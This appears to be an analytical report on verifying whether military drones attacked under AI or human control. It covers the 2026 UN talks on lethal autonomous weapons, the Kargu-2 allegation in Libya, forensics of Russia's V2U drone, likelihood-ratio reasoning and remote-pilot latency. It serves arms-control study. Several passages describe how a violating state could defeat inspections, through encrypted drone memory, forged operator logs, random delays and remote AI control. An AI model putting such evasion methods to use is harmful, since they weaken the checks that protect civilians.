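# Detecting illicit AI control over military systems: what verification would need to observe

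## What rule would be checked, and why it is hard to check

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely operated weapon is also uncrewed, but a person at a distance chooses its targets and orders its attacks. A small attack drone with a camera, a radio link and an explosive charge can be either. It is remotely operated when a pilot watching the video picks the target, and autonomous when onboard software picks it.

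Military writers describe the human role by its place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, no attack happens unless a person orders it. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Proposed rules usually reserve the loop's critical functions for people. In most proposals, these are selecting a target and attacking it. Navigation and obstacle avoidance are not critical functions, and few states object to machines doing them.

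Human control is less clear in practice than the labels suggest. A person in the loop formally decides, but may have a few seconds to approve a target proposed or ranked by software known as a decision-support system. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, argue that lawmakers need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, and not merely whether it is autonomous. This seems right as a description of the engineering, but an inspector cannot identify a breach until someone decides how much autonomy is allowed.

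### One drone under three rules

Suppose the drone carries an AI chip (a processor built to run neural networks quickly) and software that recognises vehicles and people in the video. Whether a given flight is illicit depends on the rule in force.

A total ban forbids every autonomous attack, even on a legitimate target with no civilian within ten kilometres. A pilot who picks out an army truck on the screen and orders the strike acts lawfully, but a drone that finds and attacks the same truck by itself breaks the rule. The rule is harder to apply when the pilot marks the truck, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone steers itself through the last kilometre. A person selected that target and ordered the attack, so the flight is lawful on the definitions above. If the tracking software switches to a second truck along the way, however, the machine has selected the target, and quite possibly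 nobody will ever know.

An anti-personnel ban forbids autonomous attacks on people but not on other targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, has long favoured one, and *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, presses states to return to the idea. Under such a ban, a drone may hunt trucks by itself, but not people. An inspector who has proved that software chose the target must therefore also show what the software was looking for. A burnt truck with a dead driver is about equally consistent with a lawful attack on the truck and an illicit attack on the driver.

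A human-control duty obliges commanders to keep as much control as the circumstances call for, without forbidding any whole class of targets. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), listed ways to do this, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously. Using a drone against tanks for twenty minutes over an empty stretch of desert might satisfy such a duty, but flying it for six hours over a town with the same software probably would not. Because nothing inside the drone differs between the two flights, the evidence has to come from the order, the map and what the commander knew about civilian traffic that day. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript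 of the talks, the ICRC's delegate points out that the proposed measures set no precise limit on area or time, so there is no number to compare a flight with.

| What the drone does | Total ban | Anti-personnel ban | Human-control duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes a truck that a pilot chose | Lawful | Lawful | Normally lawful |
| Finds and strikes tanks by itself, 20 minutes, empty desert | Illicit | Lawful | Probably lawful |
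| Finds and strikes vehicles by itself, 6 hours, over a town | Illicit | Lawful | Probably illicit |
| Finds and strikes people by itself | Illicit | Illicit | Depends on the setting |

Most proposals exempt one family of weapons that would otherwise break the rule. An example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and others mount on warships to shoot down incoming missiles. Once the crew has set it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires by itself, with a human on the loop at best. It is an autonomous weapon by the definition above, and navies have used it since around 1980. The reason for exempting it is speed. Singapore's delegate argued in the same United Nations session that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. The usual exemption therefore covers defences that protect a ship or base, fire at objects such as missiles,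 and have a human supervisor. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy exempts such weapons from its extra senior review on roughly those terms.

The exemption is sensible, but it makes violations harder to prove. Because the exemption makes it lawful to own, test and deploy software that finds a target and fires on it, the existence of such software is not evidence of a violation. Later versions of the Phalanx can also engage small boats, which have people in them, so an inspector would have to establish where a gun stood and what it was shooting at before calling its automatic mode a violation.

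### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

States have negotiated on these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted "elements of an instrument", which are building blocks for a possible agreement. It deliberately left the legal nature of that agreement open. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the text.

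Paragraph 25 characterises the weapons. An earlier version, which the campaign group Article 36 welcomed in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a system that can select and engage a target after activation without further intervention by an operator. The adopted version, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing. In the United Nations transcript of the last session before adoption, the chair said the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. On that reading, the truck-hunting drone counts as an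 autonomous weapon even on days when a pilot flies it.

The chair recorded a second understanding, which distinguishes two ways of choosing targets. The people planning an attack may choose a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, or they may give the system a class of targets and let it determine which objects in that class to engage. Giving the system a class does not exclude it from the characterisation, but the understanding implies that specifying the group may. The same software could be used either way, and the difference would be in the instructions it was given.

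Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, sees a further difficulty. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon, whereas the adopted text requires only that they be "operating together". The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it. In a network where one sensor spots a candidate target, another node validates it and a third fires, the components that make up the "weapon" can change from attack to attack and may not be known in advance, so an inspector might not know which ones to examine.

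Much of the final week's argument about human control concerned the order of three words. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair's later wording was "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate preferred the new wording because the old one could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon's operation. The British delegate added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed. Greece's delegate would have kept the old wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" linked to both nouns. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States had consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control".

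The newer word order prevailed. A week later the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the outcome in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By his account, the elements require control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", and specify how people exercise them. His account does not include the phrase "context-appropriate", but much still depends on context. The ICRC's delegate had told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Just before adoption, Turkey placed on record its understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. After the report came out, Russia said that states should decide the forms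 and methods of control for themselves.

These readings matter for verification because, if they hold, a drone that struck with no working radio link and nobody watching may still have been under lawful control, exercised hours earlier by the officer who set its search area. Bangladesh's delegate warned against letting human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

The chair's summary of the elements offers a verifier little help. It covers the characterisation, the application of humanitarian law, control and judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. It mentions no international inspections, no duty to share records of attacks and no body to judge compliance. The December 2025 draft had left such matters to each state: national legal reviews of new weapons, a voluntary exchange of review practices, and "effective internal mechanisms"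 to investigate incidents. The revised draft that the chair circulated on 3 September may have offered a basis for record-keeping. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, Peru's delegate praised its provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, and a traceable system presumably has to log something. But other states could not necessarily examine a log that a state keeps for itself. According to the UN transcript of the morning session, the chair said he had cut one paragraph back to its essence to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". Turkey wanted it understood that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

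Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria's delegate complained about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by a few delegations, and warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle none of the open issues. The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 gave the group roughly that kind of mandate, for two more years, and left the legal force of any result undecided. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Existing humanitarian law binds the users of autonomous weapons as it binds everyone else in war, but there is no dedicated treaty to verify yet, so anyone designing checks has to guess which of the three rules, if any, states will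 adopt.

### What counts as good enough

Verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. In most arms control treaties, this involves declarations, inspections and satellite images. For autonomous weapons, it would also need a treaty body, an international organisation that carries out inspections and holds the data.

No verification system catches every violation, so negotiators have needed a standard for how much detection is enough. The American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze set out the best-known one in 1988, when the US Senate was considering the treaty that abolished intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He considered verification effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. A few hidden missiles would not matter much, but building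 a hidden force large enough to change the outcome of a war would take years and involve factories, test flights and crew training that somebody could notice.

Autonomous weapons fit this standard badly because a significant violation could happen very quickly. A single illicit drone strike has no military significance in Nitze's sense, though it may be grave for its victims. The significant violation would be a whole drone fleet switching to AI control, for example at the start of an offensive. If the drones already carry the software, the switch takes only as long as sending out a new setting, so there may be no preparation to observe.

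A weaker aim is deterrence by uncertainty, in which the checks leave a violator unsure of getting away with it, even if they would catch a violation too late to undo its military effect. Even poor checks can do this if the violation has to happen many times. Suppose each illicit attack carries a 1% chance of exposure, independently of the others. A state that makes 10 such attacks has about a 10% chance of at least one exposure, and a state that makes 300 has a 95% chance (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 300). But the chances may not be independent, because a trick that hides one attack, such as forging the operator's logs, may well hide all 300. Exposure also has to harm the violator, which requires evidence good enough to convince governments that would rather not be convinced.

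### The software switch

Arms control has traditionally counted objects such as missile silos, which are large, stay in place and have few civilian uses. But the difference between lawful and illicit control of a drone can be one line in a configuration file, which sets whether the program waits for a person's order before it attacks. The airframe, camera, radio and AI chip are the same in both cases. So is most of the software, because a drone that helps its pilot by drawing a box around each vehicle already does the recognition that an autonomous attack needs. Once inspectors have left, an operator can change the setting in seconds, then change it back before they return.

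This is the main reason the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress set up in 2018, judged arms control of this kind "currently technically unverifiable". The judgement is well founded for capability checks, which test whether a system could attack under AI control. A modern drone with a camera and an AI chip often could, or could after an update, whether or not its owner is complying, so the check cannot distinguish compliance from cheating. Inspectors could still look for drones that physically cannot attack without a person, and a treaty might reward states for building them that way, but that would be a rule about design, which most armed forces would resist.

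The reply to the commission is that inspectors can check whether a particular attack was made under AI control, even though they cannot check whether a system is capable of making such an attack. An attack happens at a particular time and place. If a person ordered it, that person was on duty, saw something on a screen, pressed something, and either had a working link or had given an instruction beforehand. Such acts leave traces, which states could agree to preserve, for instance in sealed attack records that the treaty body opens only in a dispute. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses and inspectors can investigate an alleged attack as well as a factory.

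The UN elements characterise the weapon by its capability, which nobody can readily verify, but the December 2025 draft framed its main prohibitions as bans on use. It also included a provision that states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons incapable of lawful use. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture from the draft of 3 September, partly because some delegations would not accept the treaty word "shall". Chile's delegate was among those who objected to the removal. The remaining text focuses more on conduct, so checks on use would fit it better than checks on capability.

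Most of the traces belong to the state under suspicion, which is a serious weakness because the state can withhold them on grounds of secrecy or write them up afterwards. Cryptography helps with part of this problem. A hash is a short code computed by a public formula from data such as a video file or a control program. Changing even one character of the data gives a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a record on the day of an attack and keep the record secret. If it produces the record in a dispute a year later, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the file has changed. However, a matching hash does not prove that the record was true when it was made.

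### How much a signal is worth

Few of the traces an inspector might find will show on their own whether an AI controls a system. A drone that reacts very fast, or flies on after losing its link, is more likely to be under AI control, but a skilled pilot or a simple autopilot could produce similar behavior. Inspectors can weigh such evidence using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a signal is under AI control than under human control.

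Suppose a hypothetical signal appears in 80% of AI-controlled attacks and 20% of human-controlled ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. The probability that an attack showing the signal is AI-controlled also depends on how common AI control is. If other information suggests that one attack in ten is AI-controlled, then of 1,000 attacks, 100 would be AI-controlled and 80 of those would show the signal, while 900 would be human-controlled and 180 of those would show it. AI would therefore control 80 of the 260 attacks that show the signal, or about 31%. An inspector who accused someone every time the signal appeared would be wrong in the other 180 cases.

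The parties will disagree about the starting odds. The same signal raises the probability to 80% if the starting odds are even, but only to about 4% if they are 1 to 99. A treaty body could reasonably report the ratio and let governments supply their own starting odds. Estimating the ratio also requires observing many attacks, or realistic trials, in which the observers already know the mode of control.

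Inspectors can combine signals. A second signal with a ratio of 4 would raise the odds from 4:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%, if the two signals are independent for a given mode of control. Often they will not be. Jamming, for instance, can cause both a lost link and an odd flight path, so multiplying the two ratios would count the same fact twice. The ratio can also fall once the parties know what inspectors look for. If a violator adds random delays so that the signal appears in only 25% of its AI-controlled attacks, the ratio drops to 1.25, and the signal raises the original one-in-ten probability to only about 12%.

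A trace with a high likelihood ratio can still have a low detection rate. Suppose a trace appears in 10% of AI-controlled attacks and 0.1% of human-controlled ones. Its ratio is 100, so finding it would raise the odds of AI control from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92%. But the trace would be missing from 90% of AI-controlled attacks, so its absence would not clear anyone of using AI control.

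## Drone wreckage in Libya and Ukraine

Most traces of an attack stay with the state that carried it out. Wreckage is the main exception, because it often falls where somebody else can pick it up, and examining it requires neither a treaty nor the owner's consent. A drone that failed to explode may still contain its computer, camera, radio and memory, and investigators can often identify the type of an exploded drone from its fragments. But this evidence may not reveal who chose the target. In Libya, UN investigators alleged autonomous attacks without publishing anything from a drone's memory. Ukraine's military intelligence has published the contents of a recovered drone in some detail, but it remains unclear who chose the targets.

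### The allegation about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a four-rotor loitering munition, an expendable drone that carries an explosive charge and can wait over an area before diving at a target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) gives its weight as 7 kg, its range as 10 km and its endurance as 30 minutes. In March 2020, the UN-recognised Government of National Accord in Tripoli launched an offensive, with Turkish support, against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, which had attacked the capital the year before.

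The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which deals largely with breaches of the UN arms embargo, alleges that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It says the autonomous weapons were programmed "to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it calls "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

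The panel's description gives no date, place or number of strikes for the Kargu-2, and the "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, remotely operated aircraft hit any given convoy. The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took the panel to mean that these attacks caused "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces, but the panel used those words for the Pantsir air-defence systems on Haftar's side.

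The evidence is hard to assess. A footnote covering the panel's whole account of the fighting lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the panel's own continuing analysis and social media commentary. Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* attributes the claim to a single confidential source, but the footnote he seems to have had in mind follows the next sentence, which is about jamming. The panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May 2020, held Turkey responsible for the transfer and included an infographic on the weapon in an annex. These details support the finding that the drone reached Libya in breach of the embargo. The panel cited no flight log, radio recording or extracted software for its claim about how the drone attacked.

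The panel was also badly placed to get them. The pandemic restricted its travel, and the visit to Libya it mentions took place in late November 2020, eight months after the offensive began. Turkey either did not answer the panel's questions about arms supplies or answered without detail, and Haftar's liaison officer did not reply to the panel's letters. A French commentator, writing in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, doubted that anyone could be sure of full autonomy without sensors to intercept the drones' radio traffic.

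The same panel thoroughly proved that the cargo ship *Bana* had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli. Its evidence was a gap of two and a half days in the ship's tracking signal, a fuel receipt from the port, written testimony from three crew members and photographs of howitzers on board. After an air strike on Tripoli's military academy in January 2020, a Libyan technical committee collected fragments and identified a Chinese Blue Arrow 7 laser-guided missile. That identification provides some evidence about control, because a person or machine must keep a laser spot on the target for this kind of missile. Fragments of a Kargu-2 would have been less informative because, according to STM's own earlier account, the same model had both autonomous and manual modes.

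Identifying a wrecked drone's type may not reveal who operated it. In April 2020, a photograph from Libya appeared to show a Warmate, a Polish loitering munition, and the manufacturer confirmed the type. Bode and Watts could not establish who had operated it, and the panel listed it under unidentified suppliers and users.

### The denial and the later readings

STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the Kargu-2 could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied only that such a capability had been used. As quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", but that Turkey's forces had an unambiguous procedure for the final order. His assurance covered the Turkish armed forces, whereas the panel had described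 an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers and had not said who operated the drones.

STM also changed its marketing. Before the allegation became public, it advertised autonomous and manual modes and "deep learning algorithms". Afterwards it described the strike as entirely the operator's work and said only navigation was autonomous. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only its language, not the technology, which seems right given the timing. But the old brochure is weak evidence too. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that contractors' claims to use artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a malign actor's claims to keep a human in the loop.

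Outside readers mostly concluded that an autonomous attack was possible but unproven. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare researcher who was among the first to report the allegation, thought the panel had heavily implied one. But he acknowledged in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether an operator had used the autonomous mode against people. Jack McDonald of King's College London, quoted in Vincent's article, was more sceptical. He noted that missiles and howitzers were also fired in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The UNIDIR commentary said the drones may only have locked on to objects and tracked them, much as heat-seeking missiles do.

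The panel's sentence about connectivity could be true even if no machine chose a target. In a 2018 video, STM advertised the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". A Kargu-2 sent to coordinates needs no data link after launch, but a person has picked the place it will hit. Only the word "find" in the panel's summary suggests a drone that searches for targets on its own, and the panel did not explain its basis for using that word.

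In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu considered the debate misdirected. He thought it mattered more whether the drone could tell soldiers from civilians and spare the wounded or surrendering, and that a commander could meet the legal obligations by confining it to an area without civilians. He may well be right under a rule requiring human control, but under a ban on all autonomous weapons, or on those that target people, a violation would still depend on whether a person or the drone selected the target.

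To settle that question, investigators would have had to tie one drone to one attack and then reconstruct the choice of target. They would have wanted most of the following:

- a recovered Kargu-2 with readable memory, plus a serial number, time and position linking it to a known strike
- its mission file, to see whether the operator had entered coordinates, marked an object on the screen or specified a class of targets to look for
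- its software, to see whether the attack routine waited for an order when the link was lost
- a radio recording of the last few minutes, although silence would fit a jammed drone as well as an independent one
- the log of the ground control station, or a credible account from the operator

The first three depend on who reaches the wreck. In Libya, the government's forces were advancing, so drones that fell among Haftar's retreating troops probably lay on ground that the government soon held.

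### What Ukraine found in the V2U

Ukraine is better placed to examine wreckage, because Russian drones that fail to explode often come down on ground it controls. One of them is the V2U, an attack drone that carries a 3.5 kg payload and can fly for up to an hour. SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony, Intel components* dates its first use to about February 2025. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of its construction, electronics and suppliers that June, when Russian forces were using it around Sumy in the north-east.

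The V2U's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small module that serves as its AI chip. The camera uses a Sony IMX477 sensor, which hobbyists can also buy on a camera board for the Raspberry Pi computer. The drone also has a laser or similar rangefinder, a solid-state drive and an Intel card for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* notes that the drone has only one satellite-navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. Instead, it presumably navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain.

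The drone communicates through a modem that uses a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, Russian operators can use this link to take manual control, steering by video from the drone's camera.

Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U's key feature as its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The technical analysis on its sanctions portal more cautiously describes the drone as detecting and recognising objects, with "automatic targeting possible". Both statements describe what the drone can do, and the same hardware would also let a pilot choose the target over the mobile network. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless, but also in understanding them correctly.

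The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published the same month, described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy drones with AI. The chance that a given Russian drone had selected its own target was therefore probably low then, and finding an AI chip in the wreckage would not have raised it much.

### From parts to software

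Drone forensics usually begins with the parts. Investigators photograph the circuit boards, read the markings and serial numbers, and ask manufacturers who bought the components. In the V2U's case, this led to two Russian and two Chinese companies. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* notes that the drone's modem carries Russian markings but contains Chinese components. Tracing parts provides good evidence for sanctions and helps establish what the drone could do. For instance, a camera drone with no infrared sensor would struggle to find people at night. But the parts cannot show which of its possible modes the drone was in.

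Flight logs are more useful for working out whether a person or software was controlling the drone. Many small drones run open-source autopilot programs such as ArduPilot, which can record position, altitude, the pilot's stick movements and each change of flight mode. If stick movements continue until the end of the log, a person was probably flying. If they stop forty seconds before impact, the pilot may have lost the link, handed over to tracking software after marking a target, or had no part in choosing one. The log narrows the possibilities, but investigators also need the images to interpret it.

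Stored images can show what the camera recorded and, if the program saves its working data, which objects it had detected and when an operator marked one. An investigator might also be able to match the V2U's terrain photographs to a map and learn roughly where the drone was meant to fly, including whether that was a narrow route to one building or a wide search area over a town.

A Ukrainian network operator may have records of the SIM card's connections, which would provide evidence from outside the drone. Live video at, say, 2 megabits per second would use about 150 megabytes in ten minutes, while position reports would use very little. Heavy uploading until impact would suggest that somebody was watching, although it could not show who chose the target. dev.ua reported in 2025 that Ukraine was considering compulsory identification of mobile users, which might make such cards harder for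 Russia to obtain. That would help Ukraine's defence, but investigators would lose a source of evidence.

The most informative step is to extract the software. Investigators copy the drive, then look for the recognition model, the list of object types it knows and the program that acts on a detection. A list containing "person" would matter greatly under an anti-personnel ban. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* raised the concern that Russia might be training the V2U's models to attack civilian vehicles, which investigators could test by running an extracted model on suitable images. They could also feed recorded video to the whole program and see whether it attacks without an order. If it does, they have shown that the drone has this capability, but to show that the capability was used, they would also need the settings in force on the flight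 under investigation.

Data extracted from wreckage is also hard to trust, because the finder is usually at war with the state it accuses and could plant a file. Copying the memory in front of neutral witnesses and publishing a hash of the copy would expose later changes, but not tampering between the crash site and the laboratory.

### A drone that cannot receive commands

Investigators will often have a drone's hardware but no readable memory. Kallenborn proposes two inferences for such cases in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), an essay based on Kallenborn and Plichta's longer article, *Sherlock Drone*. The first is that a drone that seems unable to receive remote input very likely operated autonomously.

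This is sound if "autonomously" means without a person steering, since a missing receiver rules out remote operation during the flight. But it does not show that the machine selected the target, because a person may have done so before launch. An officer may have entered coordinates for the drone to fly to. Kallenborn himself, discussing drones that attack in large numbers, mentions pre-programmed GPS routes as a kind of autonomy that has not much worried arms controllers. Or the operator may have marked the target before launch, leaving the weapon to follow its image, as the Javelin anti-tank missile does.

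Finding a camera and an AI chip in the same wreck is only limited evidence that the drone chose its own targets. A drone that only strikes fixed coordinates would once have had no use for these parts, but the V2U apparently uses its camera and computer to navigate by terrain. A simplified V2U with the modem removed could use the same parts to reach fixed coordinates or to hunt for trucks, and only the mission file or the software would distinguish the two.

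The receiver can also be easy to miss. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands and cannot be jammed. A pilot controls such a drone throughout its flight, even though it may have no radio for commands. An investigator who looks for an antenna and ignores the remains of a fibre spool would wrongly conclude that no pilot controlled the drone. In a burnt wreck, the receiver may be missing.

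Finding a receiver also doesn't rule out that a drone can attack without an operator. The V2U and the Kargu-2 both have one, and the Kargu-2 normally connects to a handheld ground station. The allegation in Libya was that the Kargu-2 could attack without using that link.

### A drone without an AI chip

Kallenborn's second inference is that the absence of an AI chip is strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, although the presence of one does not prove that the drone is an autonomous weapon. But Matthew Mittelsteadt, a policy researcher who has worked on the verification of AI weapons, notes that ordinary processors may be enough for autonomy in small drones.

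Some autonomous attacks have never needed an AI chip. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, searches for radar signals for hours and dives at their source without a person confirming the target. This task is easy for a computer because an air-defence radar reveals its position when it transmits. Kallenborn also notes that hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot at targets by themselves. His inference can therefore apply only to drones that must recognise objects in a complicated scene.

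Even there, it depends on how fast the drone must work. Suppose an ordinary processor can examine five video frames a second, as phones running small recognition networks already could in 2018. A drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 4 metres between frames. That may be too slow for dodging branches in a wood, but it gives the drone about 75 frames in the last 300 metres of its approach to a parked truck. The network would make more mistakes than a larger one on a Jetson module, but some armies might accept that. Mittelsteadt's point therefore seems right for simple attacks on conspicuous targets, but weaker for picking out a soldier among civilians.

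Both of Kallenborn's inferences are also open to the objection that the computer selecting the target need not be on the drone. A program on the ground could receive the video, choose a vehicle and send back the steering commands that a pilot would have sent. The wreck would contain a receiver and no AI chip, so it would look like the wreck of a remotely operated weapon.

A 2019 forecast put dedicated chips' future share of the market at 70%. If most AI programs came to depend on such chips, they would be less likely to run on ordinary processors, and finding no AI chip would be stronger evidence that a drone had no AI. The V2U only partly fits the forecast. Its Jetson Orin module relies mainly on a graphics processor and also has ordinary processor cores. Some Orin modules add dedicated accelerators, but the cheaper Nano versions do not. The Nano versions cost about $199 and $299 when NVIDIA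 announced them in 2022, according to dev.ua, so price is not much of an obstacle even for an expendable drone. One model is not enough to establish what most drones carried in 2025 or 2026, and there seems to be no representative public count.

Cheap AI chips could make the presence or absence of a chip weaker evidence of whether an AI controlled a drone, because remotely operated drones will carry them too. Suppose that 90% of AI-controlled drones and 30% of human-controlled ones contain an AI chip. Finding a chip has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of AI control. Finding none has a ratio of one-seventh (10% divided by 70%), which is useful evidence of human control. Now suppose that armies add chips to piloted drones to help with tracking and navigation, until 80% of human-controlled drones have them. The ratio for finding a chip falls to about 1.1 and the ratio for finding none rises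 to one-half, so both results become weak evidence.

| Parts in the wreck | How a person may have chosen the target | How a machine may have chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| No receiver, no AI chip | Coordinates entered before launch | Radar seeker, or simple recognition on an ordinary processor |
| No receiver, AI chip | Coordinates reached by terrain matching, or a target marked before launch | Search and recognition on board |
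| Receiver, no AI chip | Pilot watching the video | AI at the other end of the link, or simple recognition on board |
| Receiver and AI chip | Pilot with tracking or navigation aids | Search and recognition on board, with or without a supervisor |

Every row leaves both possibilities open, although they will rarely be equally likely.

### Few wrecks, and mostly from failed attacks

A state that expects forensic examination can prepare for it. As Kallenborn acknowledges, military drones may carry self-destruct devices and strong encryption, and investigators lack reference copies of the drones' software, which exist for many commercial models. Encryption is probably the more serious obstacle, because it costs almost nothing per drone and can protect the memory even when the airframe survives intact. If the decryption key existed only in temporary memory, or arrived by radio before take-off,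 it would be lost when the power failed.

The sample is also small and unrepresentative. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, and published component analyses cover very few of them. A one-way attack drone found intact is one whose attack failed because it crashed, ran out of power, lost its way to jamming or had a faulty fuse. Drones that reached their targets are mostly fragments. Wreckage is therefore usually better evidence of what a drone model can do than of how a particular lethal attack happened, since evidence of the attack tends to burn.

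Examining wreckage could still have some deterrent effect on a state that breaks the rule on a large scale. If investigators recover 2% of illicit drones and can read the memory of one in ten of those, each attack has a 0.2% chance of yielding a readable memory. The chance of getting at least one is about 45% over 300 attacks and about 86% over 1,000. But if the whole fleet used the same secure encryption for its memories, the chance would be close to zero however many drones fell.

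People can easily mistake a recovered drone's capability for proof that the capability was used. This happened when some headlines reported that a Kargu-2 had attacked by itself, although it was only possible that it had. At least eight of the 24 loitering munitions in Bode and Watts's 2023 catalogue appeared to have target or object recognition software, according to advertising and other descriptions. But manufacturers presented most of the 24 as weapons that strike only after a person has approved the target.

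## Drone swarms and reaction times seen from outside

Defenders and foreign sensors can film a drone attack, track it by radar or pick up its radio signals without recovering a drone or getting the owner's consent. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a German physicist who studies disarmament, names two kinds of behaviour that might suggest a breach. One is a reaction that seems too fast for a person. The other is a swarm attack by so many independent sub-swarms that directing them would take an unrealistic number of operators. Kallenborn also proposes speed and scale as signals. Altmann treats such behaviour as grounds for asking a state to open its sealed records of an attack. The signals don't need to prove AI control to justify a request, but they must be reliable enough that governments keep taking the requests seriously.

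### How long a remote pilot takes

When something changes in front of a remotely operated drone, the picture has to reach the operator, who must notice the change, decide what to do and send a command back. Engineers have measured how long most of these steps take, though mainly on civilian drones.

In *ReDrone5G*, Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026) flew a camera drone using a commercial 5G network in Turkey and a private one in Norway. Video took an average of 77.5 milliseconds (ms) to reach the ground station on the commercial network and 43.1 ms on the private one. A command and its acknowledgement together took 98 ms on the commercial network and 67.5 ms on the private one, so the command alone probably took about half as long. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a typical delay of 0.25 to 1 second in each direction for aircraft flown from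 far away by satellite.

The figure for the pilot comes from *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza, 2021), a study of the eye movements and stick commands of 21 experienced pilots in a racing simulator. Steering commands followed the matching eye movements by 220 ms on average.

| Delay in milliseconds | Commercial 5G | Private 5G | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video to the pilot | 78 | 43 | 250–1,000 |
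| Pilot's eye to hand | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Command to the drone | 49 | 34 | 250–1,000 |
| Total | 347 | 297 | 720–2,220 |

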